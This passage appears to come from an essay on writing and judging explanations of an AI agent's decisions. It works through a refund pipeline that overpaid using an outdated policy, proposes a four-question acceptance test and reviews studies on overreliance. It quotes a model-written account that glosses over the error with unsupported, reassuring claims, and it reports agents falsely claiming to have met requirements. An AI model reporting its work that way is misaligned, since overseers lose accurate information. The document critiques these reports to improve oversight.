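*AgentStepper* (2026), which describes a similar tool, reports a user study that does have an answer key. Participants get a run that failed because of a particular bug in the agent's program and have 12 minutes to find it, so the researchers can mark each answer right or wrong.

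### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Most readers of the refund account will never open a debugging tool, but some will want to check a sentence, and an auditor may want to check all of them. The Minimal Explanation Packet that Raza and colleagues propose as a standard record is a way to keep the account and its support together. Chaduvula and colleagues define its three parts:

- the explanation itself
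- the evidence and context behind it, such as the user's request, the tool calls and the retrieved documents
- signs of how reliable the explanation is, such as the result of a replay or a list of violated criteria

Their example of the first part, for an agent that books flights, is a trace that links the agent's reasoning to its actions. That may suit a developer, but a customer could receive a complete packet and understand none of it. It makes more sense to put a short account first and move the trace to the second part.

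For the refund, the second part would hold the exact input to step 3, both editions of the policy and the shop's rules on spending limits. The third part would hold the results of the 80 re-runs and the "ungrounded" label from the report. The shop can then use the same packet to write a different account for each person who asks.

Chaduvula and colleagues used the packet to organise their own analysis and didn't test it with readers. It is a sensible way to arrange the material, but a full packet can still contain a bad account, so somebody has to judge the account.

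### An acceptance test

The person who judges an explanation is often a manager or complaints officer who couldn't have written it. She can use four questions to assess it. The questions are a working rule and haven't been validated, and someone who didn't write the explanation needs to answer the last two.

**1. Does each factual claim point to a record?** The judge should open at least the records behind the main claims, because a reference alone doesn't show that the record supports the claim. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, but also one in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support.

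**2. Did someone test the cause?** The writer needs to support each causal claim with a test in which someone changed the suspected cause, or clearly label the claim as untested.

**3. Can the reader predict what a changed input would do?** The writer can test this by describing a slightly different case and asking the reader what the pipeline would do, first without the account and then with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this comparison to test explanations of language models' answers. If the reader's prediction doesn't improve, she hasn't learned from the account how the decision works, even if she enjoyed reading it.

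Finding out whether a different input would have changed the decision requires running the pipeline on that input. Models' own explanations are a poor substitute, judging by *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. Ordinary explanations didn't help. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because they contained confident, specific claims about changed inputs that were often false.

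**4. Can the reader name her next action?** It has to be something she is able and allowed to do. Under the checklist in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), researchers identify their audience and the decisions their findings make possible, and the writer of a one-page account can do the same. *Position* (2026), which argues for firmer foundations in explainability research, says that explanations without any control can frustrate people.

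An account that fails the first question should go back to its author. One that fails the second may need only the word "untested" added. If an account fails the third or fourth, the author usually wrote it for the wrong reader.

### Two accounts of the €200

Here is an account that the head of customer service might receive from a model that had read the trace:

> The AI agent carefully reviewed the customer's complaint and our refund policy. Because the delay was serious and the customer was clearly upset, it determined that a full refund of €200 was appropriate. All steps completed successfully. We will continue to monitor the system.

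It is short, polite and easy to understand. Most of it also resembles the trace, which contains a complaint, a policy and five successes.

The clerk can do better with the results of her re-runs. Suppose that all the runs with the 2026 policy that didn't choose €200 chose €40. She writes:

> The shop paid €200 for a late order when the current policy allows €40. The pipeline had used the 2025 refund policy, which refunds the full price (trace, steps 2 and 3). The old policy caused the overpayment. We ran the decision 20 times with each policy and changed nothing else. With the 2025 policy, all 20 runs chose €200. With the 2026 policy, 17 chose €40 and three chose €200 (re-runs, tests 1 and 2). We don't know why the search returned the old policy or why three runs with the new one still chose €200. The instruction to be generous to unhappy customers may explain those three runs, but our test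 was too small to tell (re-runs, test 4). The payment was above the €100 limit, and we found no approval for it (refund rules; approvals folder and email). While the old policy is in the policy store, we expect full refunds for late orders of any size. We recommend moving the 2025 policy to the archive today and checking that the policy store has the 2026 policy. If it doesn't, we recommend switching off automatic refunds for late deliveries until someone has loaded it.

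To test the third question, the judge picks a new case in which an €80 order arrives one day late and the old policy is still in the store. When the clerk runs this case, the pipeline decides on €80.

| Question | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Does each claim point to a record? | No. It gives no references, and nothing in the trace shows that the delay was serious | Yes |
| Did someone test the cause? | No. Most re-runs with the same complaint and the new policy chose €40, so the delay and the customer's mood weren't enough | Yes for the policy. It marks the other two questions as open |
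| Can the reader predict the new case? | No. She would expect a small refund for a small delay | Yes, €80 |
| Can she name her next action? | No. "Monitor" doesn't tell her what to do | Yes. She archives one document and looks for another |

The second account is about four times as long, and most of the extra length is evidence and open questions. If the reader has no say in approvals, the clerk could cut the paragraph about the limit. She should keep the paragraph that begins "We don't know", because it explains why the head of customer service has to look for the 2026 policy as well as remove the old one.

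She also writes "we found no approval" rather than "nobody approved it", in case a manager agreed by phone.

An account can pass all four questions and still be incomplete. The clerk could have left out any mention of the missing approval, and every remaining sentence would still have passed. To check for omissions, a judge also needs the shop's list of requirements.

### Does a clear account make people trust too much?

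Someone could object that the second account is more dangerous than a messy trace. A reader who has to search a log knows she may have missed something. If she gets six tidy paragraphs with references, she may stop looking.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding. The researchers built an interface for checking the work of a web-browsing agent. It listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, marked each item with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and showed the agent's assumptions. Every item linked to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve employees of a technology company each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace.

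People judged answers correctly 77% of the time with the new checklist interface (37 of 48 judgments) and 73% with the ordinary one (35 of 48). When they caught a wrong answer, it took them 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but their confidence in these mistakes was higher with the new one, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

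With 12 people, the size of the effect on confidence is very uncertain. A likely cause is that the researchers filled in the ticks from the agent's own trace, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. An agent's statement that it did something doesn't pass the acceptance test, which requires a record that supports the claim.

An earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests that a clear description of a reasonable-looking process can lead people to accept wrong answers. They compared three ways of summarising a run. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the gap is only a rough guide. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable. The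 first refund account could lead to the same mistake because it describes a sensible process but leaves out which policy the agent read.

The evidence in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) is more mixed than the title suggests. The study gave 125 people difficult science and maths problems, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew the basics but couldn't solve the problems themselves. They were in five groups, which saw different explanations or none.

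| What people saw | Answers accepted | Judgments that were right | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57% | 54% | 47% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 66% | 58% | 44% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 57% | 60% | 41% |

One-sided explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Going by the reported figures, people accepted about 58% of the wrong answers when they saw only arguments in favour, 53% when they saw no explanation and 47% when they saw both sides. With roughly 100 wrong answers per group, these differences could be due to chance. People did worst on the measure in the last column, which Palod and colleagues call false trust, when they saw no explanation. The study therefore gives some support for presenting both sides, but none for withholding explanations.

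The clerk's paragraph of open questions is a modest form of the case against her own account. She could also give the best reason to doubt her main claim, for instance that she tested only one complaint.

Making the reader do something also helps. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that teach them how reliable the system is. Asking readers to be generally vigilant is unlikely to be enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked work done by AI agents. Although they tested the work and looked at the results, they didn't do the particular check that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about as confident when a task's defects were hard to find as when they were easy to find.

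An account should therefore include a check that could prove it wrong. In the refund case, the head of customer service can open the document the search returned and check the year on it. If it's the 2026 edition, the clerk's explanation is wrong, and nobody should archive anything until she has found out why.
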